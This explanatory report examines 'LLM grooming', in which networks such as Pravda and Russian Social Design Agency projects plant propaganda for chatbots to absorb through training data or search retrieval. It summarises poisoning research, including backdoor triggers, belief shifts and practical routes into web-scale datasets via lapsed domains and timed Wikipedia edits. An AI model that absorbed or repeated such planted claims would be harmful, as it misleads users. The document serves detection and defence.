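# LLM grooming and authority mimicry: detecting, measuring and countering planted text in language-model training data

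## How planted text reaches a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, mostly copied from the public web, and then turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, usually with access to a search engine. Since anyone can publish on the web, anyone can try to influence what a chatbot tells its users. *LLM grooming* means publishing large amounts of content online so that language models absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, introduced the term in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025) to explain why Pravda, a network of automated pro-Kremlin websites, published so much despite attracting so few readers.

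In January 2025, after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot who was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish Defence Command replied that it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that several chatbots nevertheless repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which audits chatbots and sells AI developers data for screening out false claims, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. She treats the story as a *planted claim*, one that someone puts online to influence what models say, though state media presumably also had human audiences in mind.

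A story like this can get into a chatbot's answer through the text developers used to train the model, or through a web page the chatbot finds when someone asks a question.

### Into the training corpus

Suppose an article about Hansen appears on a site made to look like a regional newspaper. Before a model can learn from the article, a crawler has to find it. Crawlers are programs that follow links from page to page and save copies. Many developers start building their training data from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl every month. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), each release holds roughly two billion pieces of content.

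Extraction software then reduces each saved page to plain text, discarding menus, navigation and other boilerplate. This removes most of what made the site look like a newspaper, such as the masthead and column layout, but the paper's name, the byline and the journalistic tone can remain.

Filtering comes next. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) follows planted web comments through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented English corpus, and describes the usual sequence. Simple rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A language detector then removes text that does not score as English. A *quality filter* rates what remains, typically by its resemblance to Wikipedia or its educational value, and deduplication removes copies. The resulting text is the *training corpus*. None of these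 steps checks facts, so a quality filter treats a fluent news story about a Danish pilot's death as ordinary good text whether or not he died.

Most crawled pages never reach a training corpus. *Inclusion probability* is the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a given corpus, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) provides limited evidence about it. The study covers tools that people use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which feeds a crawler a maze of machine-made nonsense. Two Common Crawl releases from 2025 held 36 pages from one such maze. The researchers searched the matching parts of FineWeb, a corpus built from those crawls, and found only one of the pages, which the language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. Thirty-six pages of gibberish are no basis for estimating how well-written propaganda would fare, but they do show that a page can be in a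 crawl and still be left out of a corpus built from it.

Developers can also exclude sources by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites, before training. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda this way.

Developers use the surviving text for *pretraining*. They run the model over it and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. The article shifts many of these numbers very slightly, which makes a phrase about a fatal strike a more probable continuation of Hansen's name but leaves no entry for him that anyone could look up and delete. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it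 on example conversations, a step called *instruction tuning*, and often add a round of training on people's preferences between answers.

Planted text takes time to reach a model. Llama 3.1 405B, the large Meta model that DFRLab tested, was trained on text up to December 2023. Pravda published most of its articles after that date, so they can have had little effect on this model, whatever their effect on later ones.

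### Into an answer through search

With *retrieval*, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine when the user asks a question and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text, and its weights do not change. A page can therefore affect an answer as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and it has to rank high enough in the search results instead of passing the filters of a training corpus.

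As a test, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota contest that had never happened and put him first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he relates in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The incident record in OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) adds that both Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results repeated it. Germain didn't need to publish many pages or imitate a known news outlet, because nobody else had written anything on the subject.

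The Hansen story probably reached language models this way too. Just over five months passed between the strike and Sadeghi's article, which left little time for a developer to crawl the story, filter it, train a model on it and release that model. Sadeghi does not distinguish between the two routes, so this is an inference from the dates.

### How far each kind of error can be undone

The distinction between retrieved text and training data matters most to whoever has to repair the damage. A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a bad page the same day it learns of the page. After Germain published his account, Gizmodo tried the question again and found that Google no longer named any prominent hot-dog-eating technology journalists and ChatGPT no longer named Germain. The companies may have intervened, or the search results may have filled up with coverage of the hoax, but the correction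 took no retraining in either case.

Blocking Pravda's domains does not remove its claims from the rest of the web, because Pravda republishes material from other sources. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated the same falsehoods from other unreliable sites. Pravda also keeps adding new domains, so a blocklist of its addresses goes out of date almost immediately.

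Experiments suggest that later training can remove some effects of planted text from a model's weights, though DFRLab holds that "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the individual weights) on corpora in which 0.1% of the data was hostile, then put them through ordinary assistant training. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable afterwards, including a set of false facts and product preferences, the type of effect a propagandist would want.

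Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how much of the effect remained after instruction tuning. About 40% remained in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In those two larger models, almost none remained when the planted text had no question-and-answer labels. The loss was a side effect of tuning, since the tuning data contained nothing aimed at the planted preferences.

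So planted text can persist through later training, but its effect weakens by an amount that depends on the model and the form of the text. Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots. Developers cannot count on later training to remove a particular claim as a side effect, and they have no equivalent of the domain block to use instead. They can act on the training route most easily before training, as the makers of TildeOpen did.

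### Names for campaigns and for their effects

The American Sunlight Project distinguished LLM grooming from search engine optimisation, the practice of making web pages rank well, by its malign intent to make AI systems reproduce a narrative. Outsiders have to infer that intent. The Project considered two other explanations for Pravda, both involving human audiences. The network may have wanted to saturate the web so that readers and secondary sources would find its stories, or it may have relied on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they have encountered several times. The Project thought the explanations were compatible. Some actors do state the aim openly. Sadeghi quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quote shows what Dougan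 hoped to achieve but is little evidence of whether the method works.

*Flooding* is publishing very many pages that repeat the same claims, whatever the pages' apparent quality. The standard example is Pravda, which the American Sunlight Project estimates publishes at least three million articles a year. *Authority mimicry* is making a false claim look as if it comes from a credible source, such as a newspaper, encyclopedia, think tank or journal. Sadeghi's examples are the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", Russian propaganda fronts named like American local papers. The practice is older than chatbots. Stanford FSI's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* describes research bodies that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, invented. It notes that an American military law journal cited a piece on the annexation of Crimea by one of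 them, the NBene Group. A campaign can use flooding and mimicry together, and the two may well affect a model differently.

A *data void* is a topic with little reliable material online. Before January 2025, the only Jepp Hansen on the web was an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant, so a few false articles could dominate what a crawler or search engine found. Chatbots did much better on the Bucha massacre, which news organisations had covered heavily in many languages. In NewsGuard's test, every chatbot identified it as a Russian atrocity except DeepSeek, which gave China's official position.

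*Data poisoning* means deliberately changing a model's behaviour through its training data. The American Sunlight Project regarded LLM grooming as similar but more covert. The two overlap when planted text enters a training corpus and changes the model, but not when the text reaches the model only through search, which leaves the training data unchanged.

Poisoning can produce two quite different results, which are often confused. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues trained models that produced gibberish when the trigger was present, in some cases every time, but whose output was otherwise indistinguishable from that of clean models. A *belief shift* is a change in what a model asserts or rates as likely about the world, with no trigger needed. In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been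 through assistant training told a user that Texas was smaller than California and gave invented areas in square miles to support the claim.

Finding a backdoor requires guessing its trigger. Anyone can come across a belief shift by asking the right question, but proving that planted text caused it is harder, since models also make mistakes and have leanings without planted text. Even the clean models that Graf and colleagues trained for comparison favoured the target brand slightly more than half the time.

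### The first demonstrations

Research on data poisoning is older than LLM grooming. For years most of it, amounting to hundreds of papers, assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a web-scale dataset.

Carlini and colleagues first looked at large collections of captioned images. The maintainers of these collections distributed a list of web addresses, and each user downloaded the pictures afresh. Some of the addresses were on domains that had lapsed, and whoever bought such a domain could decide what later users received. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought a handful of lapsed domains for each of ten datasets,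 returned only an error message to visitors, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with.

The second answer concerned Wikipedia, which most text corpora include. Developers use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, which were made on a predictable schedule. Editors usually reverse vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy permanently. From past edit records, the team estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a given copy. They called this estimate conservative but acknowledged that edit limits and bans would probably have kept a real attacker below it. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

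The researchers made no edits themselves. They searched two of the image collections for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed-domain method and found none. The maintainers of six datasets later published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user detect a swapped image. The researchers also notified Wikipedia and proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors had time to clean it.

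These methods let an attacker know in advance that the altered material will be in the dataset, but a groomer who publishes on the open web can't be sure of this. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, by Graf and colleagues' figures. Nearly all the rest come from general web crawls, where a publisher can only put pages up and hope they end up in the dataset.

### What an investigator has to establish

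Because of that uncertainty, an investigation into whether a campaign has changed a model starts by establishing which claims were planted, in what wording, on which sites and from what date. If the model's training data ends before that date, the planted text cannot have affected its training. Otherwise, the next step is to find out whether the text entered the training corpus. A copy in Common Crawl does not prove that it did. If the text never entered the corpus, training on it cannot explain the chatbot's behavior.

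Even if planted text gets into the training data, there may not be enough of it to affect the model. DFRLab and others cite an experiment in which 250 documents sufficed, but those documents installed a backdoor, and a belief about the war in Ukraine may need more or fewer. The apparent source may also matter, so that ten articles from an imitation newspaper might count for more than ten from an anonymous blog. Two further questions are whether the chatbot repeats the claim when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question, and whether it learned the claim in training or looked it up just before answering. On Jepp Hansen, Sadeghi's evidence covers what was planted and the fact that chatbots repeated it. It leaves open whether the text got into the training data, whether there was enough of it, whether its apparent source mattered, and whether training caused the chatbots to repeat the claim.

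## Recognising a network that publishes for crawlers

Researchers have worked out in some detail how the Pravda (Russian for "truth") network operates. Its purpose is less clear, because the claim that it publishes for machines is an inference from how the sites look and behave.

### From town portals to Pravda

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, revealed the network in February 2024 in a technical report, *Portal Kombat*. Its investigators began with the French-language Pravda site and found 193 others with the same page template, browser icon or range of server addresses.

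The oldest 147 sites date from as early as 2013 and are named after Russian and Ukrainian localities. They carry mostly harmless local news about sport, festivals and official events, with some political material from state media. Between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine, including sites for Kherson and Mariupol. In June 2023 they launched five sites under the Pravda name, one each for France, Poland, Spain and the German-speaking countries, and one for both Britain and the United States.

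Archived copies of the older sites credit their "development and technical support" to TigerWeb, a web company in Simferopol, Crimea, headed by Yevgeny Shevchenko. In a second instalment two days later, VIGINUM confirmed that TigerWeb had helped create and run the network. It also pointed to similarities with Inforos, a group of websites that the United States attributes to the GRU. Both networks registered many sites in 2013, almost none for the next five years, and started again around the beginning of 2019. VIGINUM hypothesises that TigerWeb is a contractor for a client that VIGINUM could not identify. The Czech portal Centrum.cz calls Shevchenko the network's founder and operator, and reports that the EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

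Pravda grew quickly after its exposure. By early 2025 the American Sunlight Project had counted 97 sites, including editions devoted to NATO, Emmanuel Macron and the Basque language. The Syrian edition appeared shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

### Where the text comes from

Pravda's software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them automatically. The network publishes no articles of its own. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, worked out how the sites' pages request articles from the server and used the same interface to collect the articles. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, published with CheckFirst in April 2025, lists the news agency TASS as the most frequent source, with 136,000 articles, ahead of RIA Novosti with 99,000. One French-language Telegram channel, @Vbachir, supplied 53,600,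 about as many as the state broadcaster RT.

In 2026 Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the German edition. According to Centrum.cz, she found that 80% of the edition's sources were Telegram channels. Some belonged to Russian state media, others to accounts whose names translate as "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". The articles included invented stories and deepfake photographs.

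The translation software makes recognisable mistakes. A French article about Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, called her "The Column". Many editions write BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil and Russia, as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian abbreviation. An investigator can search for such errors to find copies of Pravda text on other sites.

It is much harder to show that Pravda was a model's only source for a claim. Everything on Pravda appeared somewhere else first, so a model that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it from TASS, a Telegram post or another site that copied either one.

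### How many articles

The widely quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project. Its researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in a 48-hour period in late January or early February 2025. The counts ranged from 3 on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, with a mean of 213.4. For all 97 sites, that mean gives about 20,700 articles every two days, or nearly 3.8 million a year. The Project printed a two-day total of 20,273, which is the result for 95 sites, and rounded the yearly total to "more than 3.6 million".

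The choice of sites affects the estimate more than the arithmetic error does. The Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles counted, and without it the other nine sites would have given an estimate of about 2 million a year. But the American edition, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The Project therefore considers its estimate too low. A sample of ten sites is enough to establish that Pravda publishes millions of articles a year, but too small to establish how many million.

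DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 3.7 million articles published since the summer of 2023, or roughly 2 million a year. Their total is close to the Project's estimate of 3.6 million but doesn't confirm it, because the estimate is for a single year. Both figures could be right, since Pravda added many sites after the summer of 2023 and its output in early 2025 was probably well above the average. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported the 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024, although the Project had extrapolated it from two weeks of 2025.

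NDR's figures for the German edition are harder to reconcile. Centrum.cz reports more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but an average of only 100 a day in June 2026. DFRLab had counted 376,700 German articles by April 2025, so the edition must have averaged more than 900 a day since then. Either it slowed down sharply by June 2026 or someone misreported a number between NDR and the Czech article. The figure of 100 isn't reliable evidence of a decline unless NDR's own data confirms it.

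### How many sites

Counts of Pravda's sites differ mainly because people define "site" differently. The operators have changed their address system several times. They began with a separate domain for each country, moved the editions to subdomains of a single domain with two-letter country codes, and later replaced the codes with full names. The old addresses redirected to the new ones, so one edition can have several addresses. NL Times' *Russian disinformation network infects AI chatbots, Dutch investigation finds* summarises the work of Pointer, the Dutch investigative programme that made the latest count.

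| Count | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 193 | VIGINUM, February 2024 | Five Pravda sites, 41 sites for Ukraine and 147 older portals |
| 182 | American Sunlight Project, February 2025 | All known Pravda domains and subdomains, including those that redirect |
| 97 | American Sunlight Project, February 2025 | Distinct Pravda sites behind those 182 addresses |
| 150 | NewsGuard, according to Axios | Pravda sites plus about 40 Russian-language sites named after Ukrainian regions |
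| More than 400 | Pointer, according to NL Times | Websites in a network present in 68 countries |

Without the Ukrainian sites, NewsGuard's count is about 110, close to the Project's 97. Pointer's figure may include addresses that redirect. If so, the network has grown less than the increase from 97 to 400 suggests. Distinct sites are the right unit for estimating output, but a blocklist needs every address, including the old ones.

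### The case for a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project concluded that Pravda's most likely intended audience was automated because the sites published so much and served human readers so badly. The sites had no search function, photos and videos overlapped, and scrolling down a homepage loaded few or no further articles. According to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, the American edition had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. In two days of January 2025, it published more than three times as many articles as it had received visits in all of December.

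Pravda's social media accounts also had small audiences. Half of its 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its 12 working accounts on X all followed one another and had few other followers. RT, by contrast, runs well-designed sites with working search. The American Sunlight Project reasoned that operators who wanted human readers would have spent money on attracting them, as other Russian operations do. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, which the Project published in 2026, still bases this inference on an interface "so hostile to human users". Bews took the same view of the German edition, although the chatbots NDR tested named Pravda as a source in only two of 30 queries.

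Pravda has few readers, but later accounts have exaggerated how few. The analysis site Re: Russia gives about 1,000 unique visitors a month for the network's websites as a whole, while the Project's 955 visits were to one recently launched edition. VIGINUM had reported an average of about 31,000 visits each to the five original sites in November 2023, from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. That is very little for a news site, but the sites did have readers. Visit counts also leave out people who see the material elsewhere, such as in the French Wikipedia article on a naval operation in the Red Sea, to which an editor added two Pravda links in December 2023. A small readership doesn't by itself show that a network publishes for crawlers, because unsuccessful propaganda for humans would have few readers too.

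The broken pages are weak evidence because neglect would also produce them. On one day in November 2018, the operators registered 30 town portals within a few minutes, and anyone building sites that fast is unlikely to test the scrolling on each. A broken homepage also doesn't help a crawler looking for links, though a sitemap (a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers) can make up for it.

Duplication is also ambiguous evidence. The same English article can appear on the North Korean and Syrian editions, and the Project argued that more copies give a text more chances of entering a model. But after deduplication, a hundred identical copies may have little more effect than one, and the Project acknowledged that outsiders don't know how thoroughly commercial developers remove duplicates. Translations suit a groomer better, since a filter that looks for matching text will not recognise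 the French and Polish versions as the same article. However, connecting dozens of sites to one feed would produce both copies and translations, whatever the purpose.

Search optimisation takes deliberate effort. TigerWeb advertises its ability to lift sites to the top of Google and Yandex, the Russian search engine. VIGINUM found that the French site did not appear among the first results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came top for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow query about current events. DFRLab also found tags in the pages that help search engines match versions of the same article in different languages. This evidence shows that the operators care about search engines, but not whether they are targeting the people or the chatbots that use them, since a high ranking reaches both.

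The Project also pointed to timing, dating Pravda's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. VIGINUM's account of the network's history weakens this argument considerably. TigerWeb's founder had been building news portals since 2013, and the 41 sites for Ukraine, which share a template and infrastructure with Pravda, began appearing in April 2022. Nobody therefore designed the basic method with ChatGPT in mind. The operators may still have found a new use for it later, and Pravda's expansion into dozens of languages in 2024 and 2025 fits this possibility better than the rest of its history does.

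### Other reasons to run Pravda

The EU has banned or restricted many of the outlets that Pravda copies, but a reader in Germany who can't open RT's site can still read RT's articles on Pravda. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) treats the network as a way of getting sanctioned material past these restrictions. Kateryna Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media, likewise describes it as a means of reaching Western audiences. This explanation fits the choice of sources and the early concentration on Europe well, but it fits the existence of a North Korean edition less well.

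Surges in Pravda's output around news events are weak evidence that it publishes for human readers, because an automatic aggregator publishes more whenever its sources do. DFRLab found surges around the European elections of June 2024 and, on the French site, after the arrest of Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, that August. It took them as a sign that the network can saturate the news cycle. But Russian media and Telegram channels covered Durov extensively, and the surges could have happened without anyone at Pravda deciding to publish more.

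If TigerWeb is a contractor, as VIGINUM suspects, it may also be publishing to impress its client. The numbers of countries covered and articles published are easy to report, and both rise even if few people read the articles. This would explain the Guinea-Bissau edition, which published three articles in two days, too few to flood anything, but added a country to the network's coverage. This is conjecture, because no public document shows what TigerWeb's client asked for or how the client measures success.

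The ease of adding editions may also explain a good deal. Once the copying and translation software works, another edition needs little more than a subdomain and a list of Telegram channels, so an operator doesn't need a strong reason to add one, or the same reason each time. The motives could plausibly combine search traffic, sanctions evasion and a hope of influencing AI.

The evidence for automation is very strong, and the evidence that the operators neglect human readers is good. Neither proves that the operators intend to influence language models. Settling that question would take internal documents, or design choices that help AI developers' crawlers but not ordinary search engines.

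Chatbot audits can't settle Pravda's purpose either. NewsGuard found chatbots repeating Pravda's claims about a third of the time, while a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), cites a study in which only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and finds "meagre support for the grooming theory". These figures help show whether grooming works, but a campaign aimed at chatbots can fail, and chatbots can absorb text written for other readers. An investigator can therefore study whether Pravda changed a model without determining its purpose.

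### What people close to Russian operations have said

John Mark Dougan's talk in Moscow in January 2025 is still the most direct statement about influencing AI. According to Axios, NewsGuard thought the talk "foreshadowed" Pravda's strategy, but by then the five original Pravda sites had been publishing for a year and a half. Dougan was also speaking to Russian officials, and a propagandist has good reason to advertise his methods to them.

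Dougan's closeness to Russian operations is well supported. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, describes a hack of his systems that exposed his financiers and the extent of his work for Russia. His connection to Pravda is much less certain. Centrum.cz cites the EK StratCom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments, as saying that he is probably partly responsible for the network's influence on AI systems. The American Sunlight Project quotes neither Shevchenko nor anyone else at TigerWeb in its case for grooming.

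Other Russian contractors have apparently made AI an explicit target. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Olga Lautman relays Bloomberg's reporting that leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm, set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans make it more believable that someone would pay TigerWeb for the same service, but they concern a different operation.

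## Recognising cloned news sites, reference sites and think tanks

Pravda makes almost no effort to look like a respected publication, but other operations copy a newspaper's design, clone parts of Wikipedia or invent a research institute. An investigator should work out early what such a site imitates, because that determines what to compare it with. Comparing a fake *Le Monde* with the real one will expose it, but an invented institute has no original, so the evidence has to come from its registration, hosting, authors and text.

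### Copies of real news outlets

Researchers use the name Doppelgänger for a Russian campaign, exposed in 2022, that published its articles on copies of European news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. According to the Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian outlet that covers disinformation, the operators of clone sites imitate a real outlet's name, logo, design and language so closely that readers don't notice the difference. It says the clones are often busiest around elections and wars, and disappear once they have served their purpose.

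Criminals use the same method. Armenpress, Armenia's state news agency, relayed a warning that advertising posts were leading people to a copy of its website. The copy carried an invented article claiming that the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had launched an investment platform with Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and it included forged documents to support the story. The fraudsters presumably wanted people's savings and were not thinking about chatbots, but a crawler could still collect the page as a news article.

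The web address is the easiest thing to check, since a cloner doesn't control the outlet's own domain. The Armenpress copy, for example, was on an unrelated domain called Silvurean. If the address looks plausible, an investigator can check the domain's registration record, which usually gives a creation date. A long-established newspaper is unlikely to have moved to a domain registered last month. The outlet can also confirm whether it published the article. Because clones disappear, the investigator should save the page and the registration record on the day they find the clone.

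Text extraction removes a cloned site's copied design but can leave the name of the outlet it imitates. Someone searching a training corpus for clones can therefore look for pages that name an outlet as their publisher but come from an address the outlet doesn't own.

### Newspapers that never existed

Sadeghi describes the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", which do not copy any particular newspaper, as fronts that run partly on AI, and connects them with Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories about politicians. CopyCop is a network of such sites, tied to John Mark Dougan, that uses language models to rewrite articles from real news outlets. The labels overlap because Storm-1516 refers to the people and stories, and CopyCop to the websites. The rewritten articles make a site look like a working newspaper, and the planted stories appear among them.

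The planted stories tend to contain unusual names, which makes them easier to trace. Storm-1516's stories about Ukrainian corruption claim that President Zelenskyy bought the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, the Tenuta il Palagio estate in Tuscany and a superyacht called My Legacy. There was little reason for any of these names to appear beside his before the stories were published. Searching a corpus or the web for his name with one of these will therefore find little besides the false story and its debunkings.

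Text reuse is harder to detect when a language model has rewritten the article, because an exact-match search finds nothing. The quotations and the order of the facts often stay the same, so an investigator can search for an earlier article with the same quotations. The investigator can also check whether the reporters have ever worked anywhere else, whether the newspaper covers council meetings and school closures, and whether its domain was registered after the newspaper was supposedly founded.

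Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry commissioned a campaign that set up three fake news sites, according to a summary of New York Times and Haaretz reporting carried by Nordot, a news distribution service. Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran the campaign, reportedly because the ministry feared exposure. The sites took their reports from official media, and the campaign linked them to social media accounts that gained tens of thousands of followers. *Russia's AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (Siskind, 2026) claims that Russia, China and Iran share a playbook for corrupting Western elections, but for fake news sites, at least, that list of countries is too short.

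Partisans also imitate fact-checking sites. DFRLab's *Armenia Assailed by Deceptive “Fact-Checking” Groups, Part 1* (2019) examined AntiFake, an Armenian site that called itself independent and impartial. AntiFake kept a running score of Pashinyan's statements and had rated none of them true. This record was enough to reveal the site's bias without knowing who owned it.

### The Social Design Agency leak

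Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), the sanctioned Moscow firm with monthly quotas for influencing AI. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, they come from a communications platform that Kremlin and SDA employees used.

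Most of the files carry no SDA logo, so journalists had to establish whether they were genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine because the content and style resembled SDA documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. Bloomberg also found technical evidence. Screenshots in the leak showed 42 websites in the operation's content management system. Historical records of the Domain Name System, which connects web addresses to servers, confirmed that these sites had existed and that almost all of them used a single Russian server address, which also appears in the leaked files.

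Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, report another match between a leaked file and a published text. The file contains a gloomy horoscope for Pashinyan, and a similar one appeared in early May on Yerevan One, a site for Armenians in Russia. The site belongs to SNG Media, which the SDA appears to be behind. The newest files in Bloomberg's set are from April, so the horoscope in the file probably predates the site's version.

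Together these checks make the leak as a whole credible, but they are weaker evidence about any particular proposal. Laine and colleagues warn that many files have no clear author, so it isn't always possible to tell whether a plan came from the SDA, the presidential administration or somewhere else.

### Encyclopedias with altered entries

One SDA proposal, dated April 14, ahead of Armenia's June 7 vote, was for an Armenian reference site "cloned" from Wikipedia. Editors would watch which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own narratives there, including invented crimes by a leading politician. The proposal promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

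Baker and Bengani looked for such sites and found three, called Spyurk, Sevan and Khachkar. All three shared one server address and were registered in January. The sites held Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. In Spyurk's article on the Armenian diaspora, someone had apparently removed the references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The web host suspended the three sites on June 9, two days after the election.

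The evidence that these sites belonged to the SDA is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and Spyurk's host has an office there. There is better evidence in the picture credits. SNG Media's sites credited Spyurk for pictures that were freely available on Wikipedia or from Shutterstock, and an unconnected editor would have little reason to credit an obscure copy. But all three sites are about three months older than the proposal. The April proposal may describe a project that was already running, or it may be an older plan that someone saved again that month.

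The German project is larger, at least according to the documents quoted in two reports. Baker and Bengani cite a January 15 planning document, according to which 200,000 web pages had been created. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Laine and colleagues quote a file that describes an AI-driven "self-filling knowledge base" with running servers and over 200,000 pages in its database. Pages in a database may not be on the web, and neither report names a site where anyone could count them.

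It is also unclear what the planners meant by "training" a platform. An outsider cannot train ChatGPT, so they may have meant publishing articles for crawlers to find, or feeding them to chatbots in conversation. Either way, the target measures how much work the staff did, and they could meet it every month without changing any chatbot's answers.

At the target of 100 edited articles a month, a site with 200,000 pages would have 1,200 edited articles after a year, or 0.6% of the total. Someone who then read 100 pages at random would have a better than even chance of finding none of them. Media.am, an Armenian site about the media, reports more than 50,000 edited pages for the SDA's "Wikipedia clone project", but its article wrongly calls the SDA a hacker group, and the number doesn't fit a target of 100 a month.

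Comparing a cloned encyclopedia with the original is therefore more useful than reading its pages at random. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so an investigator can find the version that the cloner copied and use software to list the differences. Pages on politicians, wars and elections are the ones to check first. The comparison also works on openly Russian projects. Ruwiki, a Russian-branded encyclopedia that began in 2023 as a copy of Wikipedia, calls the Bucha massacre a "provocation" and has dropped the material on Yevgeny Prigozhin's recruitment of prisoners to fight in Ukraine.

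Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last, because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. Readers therefore probably won't adopt one, but a short-lived copy could still enter training data, since a crawler can collect a page in a single visit. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, was more worried about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to notice manipulative sources.

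None of this evidence shows that the SDA changed what any chatbot tells people, and neither account of the leak reports a test of whether it did. The SDA claimed 86 million views for the false story that Zelenskyy had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai, including 10 million from 19 "project contractors" who shared it. It claimed 10.6 million for a false story that Pashinyan owned a French villa, but he won the election decisively. The firm was reporting to officials who controlled its money, so it had reason to choose generous figures.

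### Invented research institutes

The leak also includes a think tank, the World Center for Strategic Studies. Laine and colleagues found that its site was registered on March 30, 2026, and that its analyses had no named authors. One of its lead articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe was facing a political and economic crisis. Baker and Bengani report that the original paper reaches no such conclusion. Checking that the paper exists would not reveal the distortion, so a reader would have to compare the article's conclusions with the paper's.

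The project file apparently describes this site as a way to influence Western think tanks, so AI may not have been its main audience. The English version was apparently already running, with German, French and Spanish versions planned.

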